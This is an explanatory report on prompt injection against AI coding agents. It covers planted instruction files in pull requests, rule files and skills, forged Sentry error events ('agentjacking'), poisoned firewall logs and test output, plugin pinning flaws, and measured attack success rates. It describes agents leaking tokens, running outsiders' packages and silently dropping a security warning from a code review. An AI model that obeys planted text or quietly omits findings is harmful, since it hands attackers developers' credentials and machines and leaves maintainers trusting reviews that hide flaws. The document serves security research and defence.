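Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a framework that runs attacks on real GitHub workflows. For each run, it creates a temporary public repository and adds a workflow, source code and the necessary secrets. It then opens a hostile pull request or issue, waits for the job to finish, records the result and deletes the repository. The researchers attacked only their own repositories and paid for the computing themselves.

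Researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every scenario suits every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, running each one five times per model. Of the 23, 15 succeeded against at least one model. Each vendor's agents were vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity.

The instruction-file attacks had two goals: stealing a credential and making a review miss a weakness. The table shows how many of the attempted attacks worked against each model. It leaves out a separate attack that only runs up the victim's bill.

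| Model | Instruction file | Pull request or issue text |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| gemini-3-flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

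Seven of the nine models followed both instruction files, and four of those seven resisted every attack in pull request and issue text. To check that placement made the difference, the researchers gave these seven models the same instructions separately in an instruction file and in a pull request description. The attack worked only from the instruction file in ten of the 14 comparisons and from both places in the other four.

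Gemini CLI keeps Google's API key away from the commands the agent runs, but the key still exists elsewhere on the runner. None of the three Gemini models produced the key in any run when the attacker's instruction to find it was in a pull request description, but all three posted it in every run when the same instruction was in GEMINI.md.

The results don't seem to depend on the attacks' exact wording. The researchers had a model rewrite two of the attacks on Claude Code in ten ways for each channel. With claude-sonnet-4-5, the attacks succeeded in every rewritten instruction file and failed in every rewritten pull request description.

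An attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, so the clean records of claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 are encouraging but don't prove that the two models are safe. The study also doesn't show why they resisted the attack. They may have detected that the pull request itself had added the guidance, or just treated the request itself as suspicious.

Newer models weren't always safer. The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted the planted instructions, but the newest Gemini model followed the instructions in both files. All three companies have released newer models since. The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors before releasing the attacks, so some workflows may have changed.

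Whether an outsider can attack the agent also depends on the project's settings. The Gemini results come from a workflow with the privileged trigger, while the Claude and Codex workflows kept the ordinary one. With the ordinary trigger, a stranger's pull request can start the agent only if the project provides the model's key in some other way.

Instructions planted in pull requests and issues sometimes worked. OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini leaked a token and approved a bad change, and in Cline's workflow it publicly listed the repository owner's private repositories. Two of Google's smaller models also accepted a bad change because of text in its description.

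One attack in a pull request description worked against all four vendors' agents, including one running claude-opus-4-7. It filled the description with as much text as GitHub allows and got the agent to write a very long answer, without asking for anything secret. In the researchers' tests, each pull request cost the project's owner $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred of them would cost at most about $111, which is a nuisance for a company but a more serious problem for a volunteer with a small budget.

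### A reviewer that stopped reporting a weakness

The attack on reviews doesn't need a stolen credential or a shell. In the test, the pull request added a check that protects a website's users from forged requests. The check compares two secret values and takes slightly longer when more of the characters match, so a patient attacker may be able to work out the right value from the response times. A comment in the code wrongly described the comparison as safe.

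Without an instruction file, Claude reported the flaw. The researchers then added a CLAUDE.md that put this kind of code outside the reviewer's scope. With that file in place, Claude described the comparisons as properly handled and raised only points unrelated to security. This happened in all five runs with both claude-sonnet-4-5 and claude-haiku-4-5, and the equivalent attacks worked against five of the six GPT and Gemini models.

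This result is worrying because the review still looks normal. A maintainer could spot a leaked token in a public comment, but would have no sign that a warning was missing. Limiting the agent's commands doesn't help, because the attack only requires the agent to leave something out. The attack is also easy to disguise, since many companies do have a separate team for security reviews.

A maintainer who reads the code carefully before merging could still find the flaw, and should wonder why a stranger's pull request adds instructions for the reviewer.

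Whether a review has missed something is partly a matter of judgement, so GitInject used a Gemini model to score these reviews, and the researchers then checked every reported verdict by hand. For the other attacks, GitInject checked the repository directly, for example to see whether a token had appeared in a comment.

### The same files on GitLab and Hugging Face

Services other than GitHub also run jobs that copy a proposed change onto a machine and start an agent. Isbarov and colleagues repeated the two Claude Code attacks on GitLab, another code host, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. On each, the instruction files led to a stolen token in five of five runs and a corrupted review in five of five.

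Instructions planted in pull request text failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, this attack stole the token in all five runs and corrupted the review in one. The researchers suspect that the agent there gave a pull request description the same authority as an instruction file, but they didn't inspect the agent to check.

They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't apply to GitLab's own agent product. The results do show that the attack doesn't depend on anything specific to GitHub. It can work wherever the harness loads guidance from a copy of the project that a stranger has changed.

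### Why simulated tests missed the attacks

Many studies of prompt injection use a simulated environment, where test software returns an invented result when the model issues a command. Nothing real can break in a simulation, and it is faster than GitInject's method, which usually takes one or two minutes per attempt to create a repository and run a job.

Isbarov and colleagues compared three such tests, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with what happened on GitHub. They rebuilt ten attack tasks in each test and compared the verdicts for 69 combinations of attack, model and job. On GitHub, the attack worked in 14 of the 69.

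AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 working attacks (71.4%) and wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14, but they matched the GitHub results more often than AgentDojo did, in 79.7% of cases against 73.9%, because they predicted failure every time and most attacks failed. A test can therefore have a high overall agreement rate without detecting any working attacks.

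The simulators missed the attacks because they lacked what the attacks exploited. On a real runner, the checkout step may have saved a workflow token on disk. In the simulation, the model might follow the planted instruction and look for the token, but no checkout had happened, so the invented result was empty. The test then recorded a failed attack, even though the model had done what the attacker wanted. The simulators also had no harness that loaded CLAUDE.md as the owner's guidance.

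A simulator can also let through attacks that would fail on a real runner, because real runners can hide a token from the agent's commands or block connections to unknown servers. GitHub's own rules can stop an attack too. In one test, an attack worked every time from the repository owner's account, but when researchers repeated it from an outsider's fork, GitHub never started the agent.

The 71.4% figure shouldn't count against AgentDojo in general. AgentDojo wasn't designed to imitate a CI runner, and the researchers chose six of their ten tasks because those tasks depended on one. A simulator with a realistic copy of the runner would presumably do better. But a model's score in a simulated office or bank is a poor guide to whether a team's own review job is safe. The team would learn more from a trial in a throwaway repository with worthless credentials.

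### Rule files in code editors

An earlier study examined instruction files that developers choose to install. Developers who use AI code editors often copy rule files from public collections, one of which has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. An attacker who can change such a file doesn't need to open a pull request, because developers copy the file into their projects themselves.

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system called AIShellJack, which uses 314 attack instructions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The instructions cover 70 techniques, from listing the files on a computer to stealing passwords and creating user accounts. The system placed each instruction in an otherwise normal rule file, prompted the editor to tidy up a project and recorded the commands the editor ran.

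The study tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, with the models available in May 2025. Both ran with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor also ran in its Auto mode, which picks a model automatically. Cursor's Auto mode followed between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 41.1%.

The results depended on the harness as well as the model. On the same project, Claude 4 Sonnet followed the planted instructions in 69.1% of attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. The researchers couldn't determine which difference between the two products caused the gap because they had no access to the editors' internal records.

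These rates come from a single run of each test, with automatic approval turned on for all commands, so no person could refuse one. Many developers do use automatic approval, but it isn't the editors' safest setting. An attack counted as successful if the editor ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if it didn't complete the harmful action. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the successes by hand and found that 89.6% had carried out the whole action.

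The attacks' success also depended on how the rule file presented the instructions. In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, three of the five ways of presenting them worked at least 15 times out of 20, one worked once, and one never worked. The failures offer little reassurance, because a real attacker could try several versions on their own copy of the editor before publishing one.

Refusing the agent permission to run commands wouldn't have been enough. In another test, Liu and colleagues used the rule file to instruct Cursor to write the harmful action into the project's code. Cursor did so in 277 of 314 cases (88.2%). The action would run when the developer next started the program, which few people would hesitate to do.

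Both editors have changed a great deal since May 2025. Cursor now has a local sandbox that might block some of these commands, although Pillar Security researchers have found ways around it. The models have changed too, and GitInject's results suggest that some later ones resist planted guidance much better. The figures of 41% to 84% are best read as describing the first generation of these editors.

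Attackers can still plant instructions in the files agents load. These files now include skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task and carry much the same authority as rule files. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports on an August study in which Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 hostile skill files. About 96% of them worked on Gemini CLI, and between 71.6% and 74.0% worked on Qwen Code. Isbarov and colleagues point out that vendors keep adding file types that can carry instructions, so any list of dangerous files soon goes out of date.

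Vendors can't tell the model to treat all instruction files as data, because it would then ignore the real owners' instructions too. The harness needs a way to check who approved each file. A copy on the main branch has had at least some approval, unlike one on a stranger's branch.

### A repository with nothing suspicious in it

The attacks by Isbarov, Liu and their colleagues are prompt injection, because they fail if the model ignores the planted text. A demonstration from June 2026 is harder to classify. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes how Claude Code gave an attacker control of a developer's computer after the developer asked it to get a newly downloaded project running. Hall and Engelbrecht published the work through 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems.

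The repository held ordinary-looking setup notes and no obviously harmful code. The notes and an error message led Claude Code to run a setup script, which fetched a command from outside the repository and ran it. The attacker could then do anything the developer's account could do, and could read API keys stored in the session.

The harmful command was never in the repository, so neither a scanner nor a careful reader would have found it there. The attacker could replace it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history. A reviewer could still have noticed that the script ran whatever it downloaded, which is a bad sign in any project.

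Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, and it fits the definition in that a stranger's text steered the agent. But the text didn't divert Claude Code from its task. The developer had asked for a working project, and running the setup script was the documented way to get one. A person who followed the same notes by hand would also have lost control of the machine. The danger is mostly the old one of running unknown code, made worse by an agent that runs it quickly and with little scrutiny.

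Training a model to refuse instructions that conflict with the user's request does little against this attack, because there was no conflict. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including anything its scripts download. A sandbox with a strict network allowlist would probably have stopped the attacker from connecting, but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but it includes no success rate.

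### Plugins that weren't the version somebody had reviewed

Plugin4Shell, a flaw that became public in September 2026, concerns plugins, which developers install to give an agent new abilities. It is not a form of prompt injection. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a shared standard, backed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others, for packaging skills and MCP servers into a single plugin. A plugin can therefore contain both instructions for the model and software that runs on the user's computer.

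Developers usually get plugins from a marketplace. The marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit, an exact snapshot of its code, to stop the author from replacing the plugin with a hostile version after review. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. The attack worked without the victim clicking on anything or the model reading anything, which makes it similar to the flaw in which a repository's Git settings ran code before the agent started work.

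The attacker needs control of a plugin that people already use, which is an obstacle. They could publish a useful plugin and wait for people to install it, or take over somebody else's. AIR says it had earlier found 925 skills, installed on about 134,000 agents, that outsiders could hijack through the repositories behind them. AIR sells products that check plugins, so it gains from alarming figures, but two of the vendors did fix the new flaw.

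The fix is for the agent to compare the plugin code it downloaded with the pinned snapshot and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell*, an article for The Next Web, that Anthropic had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot. Google said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, so anyone who keeps using it has to trust the owner of every plugin's repository, even if the marketplace has reviewed the plugin.

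## Instructions planted in error reports, logs and test output

Error reports, logs and test results often quote text that an outsider typed, though programmers tend to treat them as facts that a machine recorded. An attacker can sometimes get text into an error report just by using the company's website, whereas tampering with a plugin or an instruction file requires control of something that developers already use.

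### From a crash to a proposed fix

When the online shop's checkout page crashes in a customer's browser, the shop's code sends Sentry an event describing the crash. Sentry stores the event and groups it with similar ones. An agent can then receive the event from Sentry's own repair service or fetch it through MCP.

The repair service is Seer, the agent behind Autofix. Sentry says a person can remove steps from Seer's plan or add new ones, such as extra tests, before it starts coding. Companies can also skip this review. Sentry lets Seer open pull requests automatically for several of its own projects, including its main product, but acknowledges that other companies may not be ready to trust Seer to do that.

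According to Sentry's *Claude Agent*, when Seer hands the coding to Claude, a managed agent starts in the customer's Anthropic account and returns a new branch. Copilot receives both Seer's analysis and details of the error, according to Sentry's *GitHub Copilot Agent*. Text planted in an event could therefore reach Copilot twice, once in its original form and once paraphrased in Seer's analysis.

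A developer can connect their own agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to Sentry's MCP server and ask it to fix the open errors, which the agent then fetches itself. An administrator can stop Sentry's agent, Seer, from opening pull requests or pushing code, but Sentry notes that this setting doesn't affect a customer's own coding agent.

Error reports can reach an agent through Datadog, another monitoring service, in much the same way. A website reports its problems to Datadog using a key meant for browser code, and an engineer can then ask an agent to check for errors. Coker (2026) reports in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access* that these keys are also routinely public.

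### What an outsider can write

Anyone with a website's public Sentry address, the DSN, can send an event and fill in nearly every field. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* lists the fields the sender controls, which make up most of what an agent sees.

| Part of the error report | What it normally holds | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Message and stack trace | What went wrong, and where in the code | The sender |
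| Tags, context and extra data | Details such as the browser and software version | The sender |
| Breadcrumbs | Actions that led up to the crash | The sender |
| User information | Which customer had the problem | The sender |
| Fingerprint | A value that affects how Sentry groups events | The sender, if the event includes one |
| Event count | How often the error has occurred | Sentry, but a sender can raise it |
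| Seer's diagnosis | The likely cause and a plan for fixing it | Seer, after reading the sender's text |

The sender supplies even the stack trace, which looks like the best evidence of a real crash. An agent could check whether the functions it names exist in the shop's code, but an attacker could copy real function names from the code that the website runs in the browser, which anyone can download.

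The open intake is deliberate, as TechSpective (2026) points out in an interview with Barak Sternberg, one of the researchers who attacked it. Any password in the page's code would be visible to every visitor, and requiring customers to log in would lose reports of crashes that happen before login.

The shop's servers can keep their Sentry address private, which makes it much harder for a stranger to forge events from them. But a server error may include what a customer typed into a form, so an attacker may be able to plant text in a genuine report.

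### Agentjacking

In June 2026, researchers at Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, showed that forged Sentry events could get coding agents to run an outsider's code, an attack they called "agentjacking". The events described in Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) contained a made-up fix, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. Sentry's MCP server passed this text to the agent, which had no reliable way to tell it from real guidance. When a developer asked the agent to fix the open errors, the agent followed the advice and ran a software package that the researchers had published.

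The package ran with the developer's privileges. According to HEAL Security, it checked whether the machine held sensitive material, for example by measuring the size of certain settings files, and sent Tenet a short report labelled as a security scan. A real attacker could have copied cloud keys and GitHub tokens instead.

Tenet confirmed that agents had run the package at real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Tenet calls this controlled testing, but it controlled only the package, which it designed to do no damage.

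Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the agents ran the code even when their prompts included an instruction to ignore untrusted data. One likely reason is that the developer had asked for a fix and the event appeared to supply one, so the planted text didn't conflict with the request. The same was true of the setup script in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration.

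### What Tenet's figures count

News accounts of agentjacking repeat three figures, but they disagree about what two of them mean.

Tenet counted 2,388 organisations as "exposed" because it found a working Sentry address for each in public places such as website code. Only 71 of them were among the top million websites in the Tranco ranking. An outsider could send events to all 2,388, but the count doesn't show that any of them had an agent reading those events. Every website that uses Sentry in the browser has to reveal such an address, so the number probably depends mostly on how extensively Tenet searched.

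Tenet's post reports that "100+" agents acted on planted errors. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* counts more than 100 companies whose assistants ran the code, while Muncaster describes more than 100 targets that Tenet tested. These are different quantities, because one company can have several agents and an attack on a tested target may have failed.

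The 85% success rate is the least clear figure. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it to Claude Code alone, while Muncaster and HEAL Security apply it to the leading agents together. The Hacker News (2026) presents it as the result of testing more than 100 organisations. If more than 100 agents acted and the rate covers the same tests, Tenet must have made at least about 120 attempts. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts or states whether Tenet counted an event that no agent opened as a failure.

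The safest reading is that 85% is a success rate from Tenet's own tests, which included Claude Code. It is not the share of exposed organisations that were hijacked. Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026) could suggest otherwise, because its summary applies the rate to all 2,388 exposed organisations, which would mean about 2,000 were hijacked.

Tenet also sells software that monitors agents as they run, and its post concludes that the attack can now be caught only at that stage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's launch on 17 June, eight days after the date on the post, with $6 million in seed funding. The demonstration is believable, since other researchers have redirected the same agents through issues and files. The claim that no other kind of control works deserves more doubt, because Tenet has a commercial interest in it.

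### Ghostjacking

Tenet presented a follow-up, "Ghostjacking", at the DEF CON security conference in August, covering Datadog, Sentry and Cloudflare, a company that filters and carries web traffic. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a hostile request, it logs the request's text. In Tenet's demonstration, an agent reviewing the log followed instructions in that text and changed the targeted company's DNS settings, which direct its web and email traffic. Coker reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code in a setup that Cloudflare recommends. For Datadog, the researchers planted a false alert using a public key, and they found more than 2,700 such keys. According to SC Media, Sentry's Seer read a forged error and repeated the attacker's fix as its own finding, which Cursor then trusted. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*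 describes all of these attacks as laboratory tests. Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable goes well beyond its evidence. Coker reports that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but many of those companies may have no agent that can both read the logs and act on them.

### Who should fix it

Tenet told Sentry about agentjacking on 3 June. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry also turned on a filter that blocks one piece of text in all events. The filter may stop copies of Tenet's test, but an attacker can reword the instruction. According to HEAL Security, Sentry thought the defence belonged in software around the model.

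Sentry has a good case that planted instructions are hard to filter out at intake. A forged event can look exactly like a real one, and genuine error messages often suggest commands, such as one to install a missing package. Filtering out every such suggestion would also remove information that programmers need.

But Sentry also supplies the MCP server that passes events to agents. At that point Sentry knows which text it wrote and which arrived in an event, so it could keep a sender's text from imitating its own advice without having to decide whether the crash was real. This wouldn't be a complete fix, because models don't reliably respect labels on their input, as Ye and colleagues found. Still, it would prevent the imitation that Tenet relied on, and only Sentry can do this for Sentry's data.

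The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the flaw to how agents handle any outside data, including support tickets and documentation. Callahan quotes Tenet as saying that the problem isn't "a flaw in any single product". This view makes harness developers more responsible, because a harness can refuse a command or cut off network access regardless of which service supplied the text. One change to the harness would then cover Sentry, Datadog and services that nobody has tested yet.

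Tenet has released free settings for Cursor and Claude Code that treat everything arriving through MCP as untrusted and require a person to approve commands that come from outside tools. Approval is a weak final check here because most testers in Anthropic's study accepted a clearly dangerous command, and a forged fix would look far more routine. After Ghostjacking, Tenet also advised denying outbound network access by default, which should be more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to spot the forgery.

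Model makers can help by training models to better resist planted instructions. No injection succeeded in the August test of Claude Code's auto mode, which suggests they have made progress. But in the results Tenet presented the same month, nine in ten attacks succeeded. The tests used different attacks and settings, and Anthropic commissioned the first while Tenet designed the second, so neither result disproves the other. A planted fix may also be especially hard for a coding agent to refuse, because following suggested fixes is a normal part of its job.

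Hyrax, which sells checks on pull requests, argues that the most durable defence is to inspect the code an agent proposes. Inspection could catch a bad fix, but it comes too late for agentjacking, in which the hostile package runs before there is any pull request.

Darinor's *Agentjacking* (2026) observes that the weakness lies in the connection between trusted components, which no vendor is responsible for. The customer comes closest to being responsible, having chosen to connect a service that accepts messages from anyone to an agent that can run commands. But few customers would see the danger in installing an official connector, so it seems fair to expect Sentry to separate the untrusted text and the harness maker to supply safe defaults.

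### A customer's note in a failed test

An attacker may not need the public address of a monitoring service. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) built a small page of customer orders and tested it with Cypress, a tool that operates web pages automatically and checks the results. When tests failed, an agent read the failures and summarized them for the team's chat.

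The page was supposed to shorten long delivery notes to 40 characters. One invented customer's note was 407 characters long, and the test that checks the shortening failed. Cypress prints the expected and actual text for any such failure, so the whole note went into the agent's prompt.

The note began with an ordinary delivery instruction. The rest was addressed to the agent and was meant to make it leave the failure out of the summary, send the details to an outside address, use a shell, and post a link containing the run's data to the team's chat.

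Mikhalev ran the experiment 55 times in November 2026 with three open models. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages (about 95%). The other two acted on it only 12 and 9 times, but they copied it into nearly every summary they wrote. Copying the note is less serious than acting on it, though it still passes the attacker's words to the summary's reader, which could be another agent.

Mikhalev reports that the restrictions around the agent stopped every attempt. The agent could read the test run through one narrow interface and post once through a separate program, the notifier. It held no credentials for Cypress, the chat service or the system that ran its containers. A model that followed the note could ask for a shell or try to contact an outside address, but it lacked the tools and access to succeed.

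Blocking the network wouldn't have been enough, because only two of the five kinds of harm that Mikhalev identifies need the network. Without network access, an agent can still hide a failed test by not mentioning it, and the team may then release broken software. In Mikhalev's design the notifier writes the facts, which presumably means that ordinary software reports which tests failed, even if the model omits them.

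Mikhalev wrote both the attack and the defence, used a single note, and ran the models without a graphics processor, which suggests that they were fairly small. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the best commercial models would behave. But the result for the restrictions is more convincing because they were tested on a model that followed the attacker's instructions almost every time.

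A repair agent can't copy this design completely because it has to edit and run code, for example to fix the shop's checkout page. Mikhalev's agent only had to read and summarise.

### The same forged error on two machines

An attacker could send the shop a forged error that recommends installing a malicious package. If the model tries to install it on a developer's laptop with Claude Code's sandbox off, only the auto mode classifier or the developer can block the installation. Either might allow it, because installing a package is a normal part of fixing a bug. The package could then read the developer's saved logins and cloud keys and send them anywhere. The sandbox would help mainly by limiting where the package could send the data.

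Suppose Seer instead passes the same error to an agent on a cloud machine that holds the shop's code but no secrets and has no general internet access. The agent still receives the planted text, because it is part of the task. But it can't download the package unless the allowlist includes the package registry. Even then, the package runs on a machine with little to steal besides the code, since the developer's personal files and logins are stored elsewhere.

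These limits matter more than whether the agent runs in the cloud. Hyrax reports Tenet's finding that the attack also reached a sandboxed Codex agent in a CI job on a cloud container. Network limits couldn't keep out text that came through the approved connection to Sentry. But the job must have allowed other traffic too, because Tenet's package arrived and reported back. If such a job also holds the keys for deploying the shop's website, a hijacked agent may be more dangerous there than on the laptop.

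Even the restricted machine has to send back a branch. If the agent adds the hostile package to the shop's dependencies, the next CI job may install it with secrets and an open network connection. A developer who tries the fix on a laptop may install it too. A reviewer who finds a new package in a crash fix should check the package before anyone runs the branch.

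## How common injections are and how often models obey them

Researchers have redirected coding agents through issues, instruction files and error reports, but these demonstrations don't show how much danger a typical project faces. That depends on how often strangers plant hostile text, how often models follow it, and how often following it does damage. These rates can differ widely. In Mikhalev's test with a customer's delivery note, one model acted on the planted text in about 95% of triages, but the restrictions around the agent stopped every attempt.

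### Searching GitHub for hidden text

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. Two thirds of these items came from a complete crawl of public issues and pull requests opened from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which extended the search back to August 2025 and added comments. The archive is incomplete, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the crawl found.

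The researchers looked for concealed text because searching for suspicious phrases had produced mostly false alarms. In one month of data, 116 of the 123 phrase matches left after filtering were false alarms. Many were ordinary English, and others came from people discussing prompt injection. In issues and pull requests, the researchers searched for HTML comments, which GitHub never displays but an agent receives if it reads the raw text.

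About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, nearly all of it unrelated to agents. Two language models narrowed these down to 13,141. The researchers then removed 7,890 that held only text from a project's template. GitHub copies a template's hidden notes into each new issue or pull request, so they look like the author's work. Reviewers checked the remaining 5,251 one by one and kept 2,281, or about 16 per million items searched.

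| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A project tells contributors' agents not to fill in the section meant for a person |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 | An outsider tries to get a triage agent to reveal its credentials |

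Only 2% of the hidden text was hostile, and there was about one attack per 3.3 million items. The second model had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but the manual reviewers agreed with only 32 of them. They found another 11 among items that the model had put in a different category, for a total of 43.

People inside the projects wrote at least 94% of the coordination text. Outsiders wrote most of the 43 attacks, but one account posted 11 of them in its own repositories as bait for any agent that worked on them. The attackers mostly used established accounts, with a median age of 2.8 years among those that still exist. Some were probably security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, and eight tried to forge its verdict on an issue or pull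 request.

Prominent projects can be attacked far more often than the average of one in 3.3 million. Nineteen of the attacks targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Google's Gemini CLI repository had received at least four by the time its item numbers reached about 29,000. That is roughly one attack per 7,000 items, hundreds of times the average for GitHub.

The count also excludes visible text, so it would not have included the hostile titles that Khan used against a copy of Cline's triage job or that Guan used against Anthropic's review tool. It doesn't cover instruction files, source code or error reports either.

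Attacks also stay available to agents for a long time, and closing an issue doesn't remove its text. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact.

The harmless uses may create a new weakness, because anyone who can comment can imitate a project's notes to its own agents. The share of new issues and pull requests with text for agents more than doubled between June and September, mainly because more projects were coordinating their agents this way. 47 of the notes recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. The researchers saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they didn't test whether the programs that read the notes check who wrote them.

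### The same attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks on five recent models, with each model acting as the kind of agent the attack targeted. Simulated tools recorded what the model tried to do. Each model had one chance to respond to each attack, and the attack text was not adjusted after a failure.

Four of the five models never carried out a planted instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, is the smallest and fastest, and it followed eight of the 43 attacks (19%), seven of them fully. Seven of the eight attacks it followed targeted triage agents, and a project that runs an agent on every new issue has a good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

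Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. In those runs the attack failed, but the issue also went unsorted. An attacker could therefore use injections to keep an agent from doing its job.

### A competition with attackers who could adapt

A test that uses fixed injection text only measures how a model handles an attacker's first attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which people could keep improving their attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

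The coding scenarios used copies of real open-source projects and conversations based on real agent sessions. A participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. After reading the agent's response, they could revise the text and try again. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the action and left no sign of it in its final answer.

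In the coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82% for agents using other tools and 3.13% for agents operating a graphical interface. Across all scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic proposed the competition, but participants saw only random names for the models, so they couldn't favor Claude.

These rates could be too high for ordinary use, because a real attacker usually knows less about the agent's task, and the organisers had asked vendors to turn off their filters. They could also be too low for an unattended agent, because an attack didn't count as successful if the final answer revealed it, and if nobody reads that answer until the next morning, it is too late to help. The most resistant models took the harmful action roughly 1 to 3% of the time, including some attempts that weren't counted for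 this reason.

Attacks also look much more successful when counted by scenario than by attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one succeeded in all 37.

An attack developed on one model can also work on another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Of the whole set, 45% worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. These rates are much higher than the competition's because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

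The 13 models date from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also run a public contest against production harnesses, which should represent complete products better than tests of a model with its filters off.

### Figures from the companies' own tests

AI companies publish test results for new models in system cards. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injections had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts in a coding environment without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose by the 200th attempt to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

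The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers a coding test with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. The rise from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.09% for Opus 4.8 may reflect stronger attacks rather than a weaker model.

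TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for OpenAI's model when an attacker typed directly into the chat and higher rates when the attack came through tools and outside content, which is the situation a coding agent mostly faces.

| Coding test | What the attacker could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, 13 models from 2025 | Revise the text after each response and retry | 2.51% of attempts |
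| Claude Opus 4.6 | Make 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adapt, with 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adapt, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Replay of real GitHub attacks, four models | Make one attempt with fixed text | 0 of 43 for each model |
| Replay of real GitHub attacks, gpt-5.6-luna | Make one attempt with fixed text | 8 of 43 |

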